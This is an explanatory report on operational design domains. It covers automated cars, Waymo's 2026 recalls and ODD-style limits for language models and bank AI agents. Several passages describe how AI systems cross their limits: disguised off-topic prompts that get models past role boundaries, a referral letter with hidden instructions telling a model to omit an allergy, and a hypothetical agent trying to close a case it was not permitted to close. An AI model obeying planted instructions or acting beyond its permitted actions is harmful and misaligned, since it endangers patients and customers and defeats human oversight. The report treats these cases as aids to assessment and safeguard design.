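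One version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, still awaits final adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

Regulators may also struggle to learn how safe these stops are. An SAE International proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that the rules require a report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success. This omission is serious because regulators need these cases to estimate *r_fb*.

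Restarting can be as important as stopping. The draft global rules required a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objected that this seemed to assume such a person would be nearby. The objection has some merit, since a car that stops across a fast lane may be safer on the verge, if it can still move. But someone may be trapped under the car, so a working engine is not enough evidence that it can move safely.

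An aircraft can't pull over like a car and has to keep flying until it can land, so something else has to take over from a component that leaves its ODD. If the fallback is more dangerous than carrying on, detecting the exit and starting the fallback increases the risk.

Stopping can also be the wrong response for a medical device. An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, stopping the insulin can endanger someone with type 1 diabetes within hours, so these pumps commonly return to a preset rate. But if the patient's glucose was already falling, the preset rate may be too much and a pause would be safer. The designer cannot choose one safe state for every exit from the operating domain, because the safe response depends on the patient's condition just before the sensor failed.

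### Handing over to a person

When a Level 3 car meets fog outside its operational design domain, it can hand control to its driver instead of stopping on the motorway. The driver may be able to drive in the fog, but the handover works only if they respond in time and then drive well.

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a study of 26 drivers taking over from automation in a simulator. The median time to take over was about 4.5 seconds when the drivers had been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The drivers were under no time pressure, so these figures probably overstate how long people take in an emergency. Even so, designers shouldn't rely on the median, which is well within the regulation's 10 seconds, because the slowest drivers would still be getting ready while the car braked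 to a stop.

A driver can be holding the wheel without being in full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers could take around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover. A car at 130 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. The regulation's attention check can show that the driver is looking at the road, but not that they understand what is happening there. If roadworks triggered the handover, the driver may steer least steadily among narrow lanes and temporary signs.

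More time and more training do not always solve the problem. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The system detected the bad airspeed data within moments and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two trained pilots in control of a flyable aircraft. They had far longer than 10 seconds to respond, but they had to work out what was wrong at night while warnings sounded and their instruments disagreed. They misunderstood the situation, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

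An insulin pump may sound an alarm just when the patient is least able to respond, because low blood sugar can make people confused or unconscious. A nurse or relative can help if the alarm reaches them. For a patient who is alone at night, the designer has to assume that nobody will take over.

Handovers therefore work best when the maker can anticipate them. A driver who gets two minutes' notice of the motorway exit has time to put down a book and look around. If a fallen load is 100 metres ahead, the car has to brake or steer by itself, and asking the driver to take over adds very little.

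### Continuing with reduced function

A system can also continue within tighter limits, most simply by slowing down, as the hospital shuttle does on a wet road. The lane-keeping regulation distinguishes the top speed a maker declares for ideal conditions from the lower speed the system selects for current weather and sensor conditions.

A system needs time to adjust when conditions change. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car whose safe gap to the vehicle ahead becomes too short when the weather changes. Suppose the car is 40 metres behind a lorry when rain raises the safe gap to 60 metres. If it slows to 2 m/s below the lorry's speed, it needs 10 seconds to open the gap. Until then, it depends on the lorry not braking hard. Fraunhofer IKS proposes checking whether the car could still brake in time if the lorry braked, and how long it will take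 to restore a safe gap. If either result crosses a set threshold, the car should start a stopping manoeuvre.

Faults in the system can shrink its ODD in the same way. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that can brake with 3 kN and whose ODD requires up to 2 kN. A fault that reduces the available force to 2.3 kN leaves the ODD intact. If the force falls to 1.5 kN, the vehicle can no longer meet the ODD's requirement. Reducing the ODD's braking range to 0.98 kN and lowering the top speed then keeps about the same safety margin as before the fault.

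They describe the cut in speed as proportional to the lost braking force, but their formula for stopping distance gives a smaller cut, because the distance depends on the square of speed. If the deceleration halves, the vehicle has to reduce its speed by only about 29% to stop in the same distance, for example from 50 to 35 km/h. A proportional cut to 25 km/h would be more cautious. In their simulation, the impaired vehicle avoided collisions with top speeds of both 5 and 2 m/s, but it reached its destination in only one of the two runs. On a motorway, a car limited to 35 km/h would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

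Reduced function suits aircraft and patients better because both need the service to continue. The conventional calculation can replace the take-off model, and the insulin pump can return to its preset rate. Each fallback uses less information and may perform worse in ordinary conditions, but it does not depend on the component that has left its ODD.

A reduced mode is dangerous if the driver mistakes it for the full one. After the lane-keeping feature switches off, the regulation forbids the car from switching automatically to another feature that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise a driver might feel the wheel moving and assume the car was still doing all the driving. Germany and the United Kingdom proposed in December 2025 that the new global rules should permit a fallback to assisted driving, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. This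 could avoid an abrupt loss of all support, but the driver would need to understand at once that they now had to supervise the car.

Every reduced mode also needs its own evidence. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends giving each mode a minimum equipment list of the subsystems that must be free of faults for the vehicle to operate in it. A vehicle may then have several ODDs, each with its own equipment list and behaviour competencies. For example, it might drive at normal speed in light fog with a working radar but be limited to clear weather without one.

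The number of possible modes grows quickly with the number of subsystems. Five subsystems that can each work or fail give 32 combinations, not counting partial faults or the weather. Makers can realistically test only some of these as reduced modes. In the rest, a shuttle can stop, but an aircraft has to hand control to the pilot.

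## Written limits and enforced limits on the road

A car can react to leaving its ODD only if its maker has built the boundary into the software. At Level 2, where a human driver supervises, a maker can instead describe the ODD in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to stay within it.

### Stated, signalled and enforced

Suppose a manufacturer designs a Level 2 feature for motorways. A **stated limit** is an instruction in the manual not to use it elsewhere. The feature still works on a country road, so the limit depends on drivers reading, remembering and obeying the instruction. With a **signalled limit**, the car detects that it is on a country road and shows a warning, but keeps steering. With an **enforced limit**, the feature will not switch on there, and if the motorway ends while it is running, the car hands control back to the driver or stops.

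The usual way to enforce a limit on where a system can be used is a geofence, a boundary drawn on the car's map. General Motors has used one since 2017 for Super Cruise, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads the company has mapped for it.

A maker can state any limit, but can signal or enforce only those that the car can measure. Road type is easy to determine because a map and a satellite position are usually enough, but the depth of a puddle is much harder to measure.

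Public authorities can set limits too. In California, local emergency officials can notify driverless car companies of a temporary "do not enter" zone. According to Sierra Daily News, cars already inside must then leave, no others may enter, and a company that breaks the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended. The order binds the company, which still has to change its maps or software so that the cars comply.

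### Driver assistance outside its stated conditions

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot on limited-access roads, which have no cross traffic, but it also worked on this highway, which had ordinary junctions. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

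The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, reported on the crash in September 2017. It concluded that the risk of misuse would remain until such systems could be used only in the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, build in that restriction, and that NHTSA find a way to verify that they had.

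In March 2019, another driver died when a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operating domain do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. By October 2021, Tesla was the only one of the six makers that had not formally answered the 2017 recommendation, according to a letter from the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy.

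Tesla's position has some support in the SAE levels, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. On an unusual road, an alert driver's judgment can also be more reliable than a map, and a strict geofence would remove assistance on good roads with a junction. But the driver doesn't know which situations the engineers designed for, and a driver who trusts the system too much is a poor judge of where to use it. Tesla's software could also already detect some road types. Since early 2016, it had capped Autopilot's speed on residential roads and roads without a central divider.

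An enforced limit on road type would probably have prevented both Florida crashes, at least with Autopilot on. It would not have prevented the March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, when a Tesla on a motorway steered into the area between the main lanes and an exit and hit the end of a barrier. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on a phone. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed its driver. A geofence restricts a feature to roads it was designed for, but the driver still has to pay attention on them.

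NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost every one it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The stated defect was that the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be strong enough to prevent misuse. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off motorways or near traffic lights, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update enforced a limit on inattentive drivers but still only signalled the limit on road type, so an attentive driver could still use Autosteer on a road with crossing traffic.

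By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 467 crashes that fitted one of three patterns. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. These figures are good evidence that many drivers were not supervising, but they include crashes on motorways, so they don't show how many lives a geofence would have saved. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and part of the remedy was a setting that owners had to turn on and could easily turn off.

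In 2026, Tesla avoided a suspension of its California licence by dropping misleading "Autopilot" terms from its marketing, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A more accurate name is worthwhile because it may lead buyers to expect less of the system, but it is still a stated limit and does not change where the feature will switch on.

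### Waymo's boundary and the flooded road

Waymo's driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to read a manual, so any limit on their use has to be enforced. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve their operational design domain (ODD) before Waymo can carry passengers without a driver. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a decision by the California Public Utilities Commission, a company must apply again before it expands the area where its cars operate.

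The approved ODD, set out in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), is very wide. It includes freeways (motorways), city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and times of day. It covers all rain and fog, and rules out driverless operation only when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can set narrower operating limits within this ODD at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside the limits in force at the time, its software is supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

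Waymo used these narrower limits on 20 April 2026, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its cars the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

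Waymo used weather and location, which it could check in advance, instead of water depth. This excludes many dry roads on days when a flood seems possible. It may also miss a flood that weather didn't cause, such as one from a burst pipe on a sunny day.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

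These 13 events led to the June recall of 3,871 vehicles, although Waymo also considered other events that it did not count. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. On 16 June, Waymo began an update meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more scope to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole fleet had the update by 29 June.

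Cars under a recall of this kind stay in service, and Waymo's kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets throughout. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected an earlier version that wrongly described the cars as out of service.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

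The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

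Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls.

| Recall | Report date, 2026 | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 1 May | 3,791 | Limits based on weather and maps; final remedy in development when filed |
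| Freeway construction zones | 12 June | 3,871 | Kept off freeways, then a software update |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November | 4,488 | Kept off freeways; no final remedy by 30 November |
| Hand signals from police and others directing traffic | 19 November | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Press reports give both 3,871 and 4,488 as the number of vehicles recalled because the figures come from different recalls. The 3,871 in NHTSA's filing for June covers only cars with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The 4,488 in Rivers' account of the November documents covers the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

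Waymo says that a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances", and that nobody reported a collision or injury (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The company also cites its wider record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

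Even 11 incidents without a collision provide very little evidence about the risk in closed lanes. If the true chance of a collision were 24% each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, which overstates the evidence when several cars enter the same closure.

### What the closed lane shows

The cars may have left their ODD without detecting it, they may have driven badly inside it, or the ODD may have lacked an attribute for closures. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

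The best evidence for an undetected exit comes from Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo's ODD covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing", and a lane behind cones is arguably not accessible. If so, the cars left the ODD when they passed the cones, and should have started a fallback instead of continuing at speed. Waymo would then need a better monitor, perhaps with a cone detector separate from the route-planning software, and a fallback suited to a lane with people on foot in it. However, this reading depends heavily on the word "accessible", and the same sentence goes on to list freeways without any exception.

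The argument that the cars behaved poorly inside the ODD rests on that list and on Waymo's other stated cause. A car that drives between cones to avoid another hazard may have detected the cones but made a bad choice. The flooded road is a clearer example, because the car detected the water and drove in. If bad choices are the problem, Waymo can leave the ODD as it is, change the software's priorities, add "stay out of closed lanes" to the list of behaviour competencies and test for it. The June update largely took this approach. It was not enough to prevent the autumn incidents, but the diagnosis could still be right. Without figures for freeway mileage, it is also impossible to tell whether the cars entered closed lanes less often after the update.

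A missing attribute is easy to find in the ODD, which has entries for road type, speed, weather, time of day and area but none for roadworks, closures or floods. Khastgir's British taxonomy lists roadworks among temporary road structures, so checking the ODD against that published list would have revealed the gap. This is a milder problem than a new condition such as the take-off in warm air, because cones and signs are visible and Waymo knew that freeways have roadworks.

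A written rule excluding closed lanes would not keep a car out of them. Lanes on any freeway can close overnight, so a car that uses freeways has to recognise closures to stay within its operational design domain. Planned closures are easier because Waymo can put them on the map and enforce them like a geofence. If a crew set out cones ten minutes ago, the car has to rely on its own perception and decision-making.

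At least some of the May events seem best described as poor behaviour inside the ODD, given the ODD that California approved and the causes Waymo reported. Phoenix looks more like a failure of recognition. For the autumn, the phrase "unusual circumstances" fits any of the explanations. The missing attribute matters most for the emergency response, because Waymo had no dependable way to exclude only freeways with closed lanes and so had to exclude all freeways.

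### Shrinking the ODD as an emergency measure

The main advantage of restricting the ODD is that it can be done quickly. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident, which it could do because it owns them. In May, it restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area events, whereas the software update began four weeks later. Engineers can also act before they know the cause. Whether the cars failed to recognise the cones or misjudged them, a car that stays on city streets cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

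Restricting service works only when the fault is confined to conditions the company can identify in advance. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). School buses stop on ordinary streets throughout the service area, so excluding them would mean suspending much of the service at certain hours. Waymo changed the software instead. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterward.

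A restriction also has to end at some point. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November, and new incidents followed its return to freeways after each of the first two restrictions. The company had also expanded in the meantime. It offered no freeway rides in Texas in June but offered them in Austin by November.

The restriction makes passengers' journeys longer. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow journeys before the cars could use freeways. Some passengers will switch to taxis with human drivers, who take the freeway and bring different risks.

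The detour can also add risk, because city streets have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Suppose a journey is 10 miles by freeway or 12 by street, and the cars cause 0.5 harms per million miles on a freeway without closures and 1 per million on streets. A million journeys would then cause 5 harms by freeway and 12 by street. The detour would reduce total harms only if closed lanes added more than 7 harms per million freeway journeys.

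There are still good reasons to accept the detour. Construction workers did not choose to share a lane with a robotaxi, and one car at freeway speed could kill several of them. The safety evidence is also stronger for surface streets. In January 2026, Waymo described its comparison with human drivers as covering surface streets, so its safety record did not yet include freeways.

The restriction also makes it harder to collect the evidence that would justify lifting it. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but it says such drivers are more likely to take over in unusual traffic. If a specialist takes over as the car nears a row of cones, engineers have to use simulation to work out whether the car would have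 driven through them.

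## Boundaries for general-purpose models and AI agents

Waymo could take its cars off freeways within a day because its maps show which roads are freeways. A company that sells a general-purpose language model has no comparable map of the model's uses, because people use the same model to draft wedding speeches, summarise medical notes and write software, and the company did not design it for any one of these tasks.

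*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) nevertheless proposed ODDs for such models. Khlaaf wrote the paper at Trail of Bits, a security firm, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

### Why assess each use separately

Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and for an AI system both depend on how people use it. A model that mistranslates a word on a menu may leave a diner with the wrong dish, but the same mistake in a leaflet about drug doses could injure a patient. Assessors therefore need stated conditions of use before they can work out what might go wrong and how badly.

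A general-purpose model comes without such conditions. Assessors who tried to cover every application would face so many that Khlaaf calls the task intractable.

The proposed solution is to assess the model separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. A hospital could likewise assess a model for summarising medical notes without waiting for proof that the model is safe for everything else.

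Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values. A system can do what its designers intended and still harm someone, so even a well-aligned model needs a risk assessment.

### Five categories and one hazard

Khlaaf uses five categories in place of roads and weather. The assessor fills in every category for each hazard. The last column below gives the entries for a neural network that looks for skin cancer in photographs.

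| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or journalism | Human health |
| Users | Everyone involved, including data labellers, reviewers and the people the data describes | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises, such as a sensor, the source code or an interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and religion | Race |
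| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money, computing power and staff | Data |

The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups of people. It leads to harm when someone uses the classifier on non-white skin, because the classifier is then more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign. Khlaaf gives this hazard a risk index of 2B. The 2 means "critical", the second-worst of four severity levels, which includes serious errors affecting many people. The B means "probable", the second-highest of five frequency levels.

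The assessor should then list mitigations, recalculate the index and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. The example leaves the mitigations blank, but an obvious one is to add photographs of darker skin to the training data, then measure the error rate for each skin tone separately. Khlaaf also does not say how to estimate likelihoods, so "probable" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

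The categories are useful for finding hazards, but they don't define a boundary. "Human health" covers both a skin-cancer classifier and software that plans hospital rotas. To write an ODD for the classifier, its maker would have to specify the camera, the kinds of mole, the patients in the tests, and whether a doctor checks the result.

The maker could also exclude darker skin from the ODD. This would accurately reflect the evidence and prevent some missed cancers, but it would deny the service to everyone with darker skin, and those patients would still need someone to examine their moles.

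### Whether language has an edge

An ODD is of little use if nobody can tell when a system has left it. A rain gauge can help detect when a shuttle has left its ODD, but no instrument measures what a sentence is about. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to explain a payment to their wife, the question might concern a bank statement, a marriage or a hidden debt, so it is hard to tell whether it falls within the chatbot's ODD.

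In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models detect this kind of boundary. They gave each of 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 21 roles, such as a medical scheduling assistant. They then asked exam questions unrelated to the role, both in their original form and rewritten by another model to look relevant.

The largest Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the study should have refused off-topic questions, but on average they answered about 12% of the plain ones and about 83% of the disguised ones. (Lei and colleagues give 70.72% for disguised questions in their text, but this matches the difference between the two averages in their table.) One of the Mistral models refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Newer models may make fewer of both kinds of error.

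These results support the objection that a topic is a poor boundary, at least when someone is trying to cross it. The best reply is to base the boundary on conditions that software can check, such as which customers can reach a bank's chatbot, which accounts it can read and which transactions it can start. The objection still holds when the text itself does the harm, because limits on account access will not stop the chatbot from giving a customer dangerous medical advice.

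### Users, misuse and dangerous capabilities

Assessing each intended use also requires somebody to decide what the use is. The hospital can do this because it chooses the model, the task and the staff who will read the summaries. Khlaaf wrote the framework partly for organisations like this, which use AI they did not develop.

A public chatbot's developer serves users directly, without an organization such as a hospital in between. The developer can publish an intended purpose, but like an instruction in a Tesla manual, this states a limit without enforcing it. The chatbot's target operational domain therefore includes almost everything people type. The developer can assess the most common uses and those most likely to cause serious harm, but it can't assess every use in advance because users will keep adding new ones.

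Khlaaf argues that an assessment can include deliberate attacks, because safety engineers can treat a threat as a kind of hazard. This matters because people who misuse a system ignore its intended purpose. The hospital could consider what happens if a referral letter contains hidden instructions for the model to leave out an allergy.

This works for attacks on a system that somebody has assessed, but not for a fraudster who opens an account with the developer and asks for convincing phishing emails. No hospital or bank is responsible for that use, and nobody will submit it for assessment, so the developer has to deal with it through account checks, monitoring, refusals and fixed prohibitions.

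Some dangerous capabilities matter however a model is used. A model that can find and exploit software flaws has that ability whether it is deployed as a homework tutor or on a bank's help desk. If every deployer assessed only its own use, thousands of them might repeat the same expensive test, or each might assume somebody else had done it.

The comparison with aviation supports this objection, because regulators also certify engines and propellers separately from the aircraft that use them. An engine's certificate saves each aircraft maker from assessing the engine from scratch, though it doesn't make the aircraft safe. A developer could similarly test a model for dangerous capabilities once, then let each deployer assess how its own setting changes the risk. For example, preventing an AI tutor from running code or reaching the internet removes some of the danger, although a student could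 still copy the code it writes.

Assessors can therefore learn something important about a model's risk before they know how it will be used, which contradicts the strict form of Khlaaf's first premise. The recommendation to assess each use is still sound, as an addition to testing the model itself.

These objections are strongest for a public chatbot and weaker for a system with one owner, one job and a short list of tools.

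### Describing one deployed agent

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to act, for example by sending an email, changing a file or making a payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment in September, proposes a standard way for banks to state an agent's limits. Three of its authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu previously ran the US agency that supervises national banks.

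MLCommons (2025) had earlier proposed rating agentic products on a ladder. A product moves up by meeting reliability thresholds for a specific task, including one for whether it "stays confined to its set boundaries". Hsu and colleagues instead describe a single deployment, because two banks can buy the same product and give it very different powers. One might let it read test data, while the other might give it passwords to live accounts.

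They define the scope of a deployment *D* as:

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the autonomy tier, *O* is the ODD, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* is the control envelope, the set of safeguards around the agent. The bank's claim that the agent works reliably applies only while the agent stays within all of these limits.

The ODD in this scheme covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list permitted actions separately because an agent that can read an account may also be able to empty it. A car's ODD needs no such list because the car can only drive.

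The tiers resemble the SAE levels for cars:

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | The person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person carries on |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person carries on |
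| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when set hazards arise | The person takes over after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the label U, for unprofiled. The bank then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

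Hsu and colleagues say an agent's tier should depend on evidence, unlike SAE levels, which depend on design intent. If the software requires approval at every step but the logs show a reviewer accepting everything without thought, the agent is effectively at T3. A bank can check its reviewers by inserting harmless but wrong proposals, counting how many they catch, and blocking any they approve before it takes effect.

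### Twelve kinds of action

Hsu and colleagues order the actions roughly by how hard they are to undo:

| Class | Action | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft something for a person | Full |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records, such as case notes | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit an internal change, such as closing a case | Partial |
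| A7 | Contact someone outside | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | None |
| A10 | File with a regulator | None, and has legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | None, and increases other risks |
| A12 | Create or delegate to other agents | Extends what the system can do |

The order also reflects consequences, so blocking a card ranks above sending an email, even though the email is harder to take back. Reading ranks lowest because it changes nothing, but a bank can't recall customer data once it has leaked. Hsu and colleagues leave leaks caused by cyberattacks out of the scheme and record the sensitivity of the data separately.

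Several agents can also jointly carry out an action that none of them is allowed to complete alone. For example, one might retrieve account details, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. The bank therefore has to list the combined action and test the agents as one system.

The control envelope draws on a catalogue of 55 safeguards. Some are in the model, such as refusing work outside its role. Others are in its tools, such as read-only passwords and caps on payments, or in the surrounding software, such as approval steps and a log of every action. The bank chooses the safeguards, and the assessment checks whether they are in place.

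### An agent that investigates suspicious payments

One of Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples is an agent that helps bank analysts with alerts about possible money laundering. The full claim is:

| Element | Limit |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent investigates and recommends a decision, and an analyst approves it before anything happens to the case |
| ODD | Alerts about retail customers, for two patterns only: structuring and rapid movement of funds. The agent works with the case system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, guidance on the two patterns and the bank's filing standard |
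| Permitted actions | A1 to A4: read case data, query transactions, look up policy, draft a narrative, recommend a decision |
| Prohibited actions | File with a regulator, freeze an account, contact customers or third parties, decide or close a case, pass on customer data except within the case |
| Control envelope | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
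| Conditions it must pass | No attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts in a narrative; detection of the boundary above a required threshold; verified handling of customer data |
| Outside the claim | Laundering through trade, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions, weaker controls |
| Valid for | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, patterns or controls |

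Structuring means splitting money into smaller amounts to avoid a reporting threshold. In the United States, banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. In a hypothetical case that stays entirely inside the limits, a US customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four consecutive days. The agent reads the account history, drafts a narrative and recommends escalating the case. An analyst reads the draft, corrects a date and approves it.

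Suppose the agent then tries to close the case itself. Its password does not allow this, so the attempt does no damage, but the attempt alone is enough for the deployment to fail its conditions. This rule is sensible because the next agent with the same fault might have a password that does allow it.

Neither list mentions writing a case note (class A5), but Hsu and colleagues count the claim as false if the agent's access rights allow any class outside the permitted set. The action limits are therefore restrictive in the same sense as a restrictive ODD, so the bank has to remove the agent's ability to write notes.

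The limit on patterns is much harder to apply. Suppose the agent follows the $9,500 deposits and finds that the money pays for machine parts at ten times their normal price. This looks like laundering through trade, which is outside the ODD, so the agent should stop, refuse or pass the case on. But the agent may have to do much of the work before it can tell whether the work is inside its ODD, whereas a shuttle can read its rain gauge without driving through the storm. The required threshold for detecting the boundary therefore matters a great deal, and the example doesn't give a number for it.

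Finally, suppose the analyst starts approving 200 recommendations an hour without changing any. The T2 claim is now false, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### What voids a profile and who checks it

A bank issues the claim and its evidence as an Agent Reliability Profile. Changes that ordinarily void the profile include a new ODD, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, new access and new ways for agents to delegate to one another. A change to the model or the software around it also voids the profile if it could alter the behaviour the bank tested. This rule is strict for agents built on a vendor's model, because the vendor decides when to update the model.

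Assurance has three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

Each part of the claim gets its own level, and the whole profile takes the lowest one. If an outside assessor has tested the permissions and controls, the bank has tested the ODD, and only a policy document supports the autonomy tier, the profile is at Level 1. This stops a bank from advertising only its strongest evidence. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has also run in a shared test environment, so that banks can compare results.

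Hsu and colleagues have not yet compiled profiles for real deployments or compared how different people classify them. They plan to start by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. They also leave open which patterns in approval logs show careful review, how often to repeat tests, and which measures predict real incidents. Until someone answers these questions, a profile is a clear way to state a claim, but nobody knows how much a good profile reduces harm.

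The profile also leaves fairness, explainability and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. A lending agent could therefore stay within every limit and still treat one group of customers worse than another. Khlaaf includes protected characteristics to reveal this kind of hazard.

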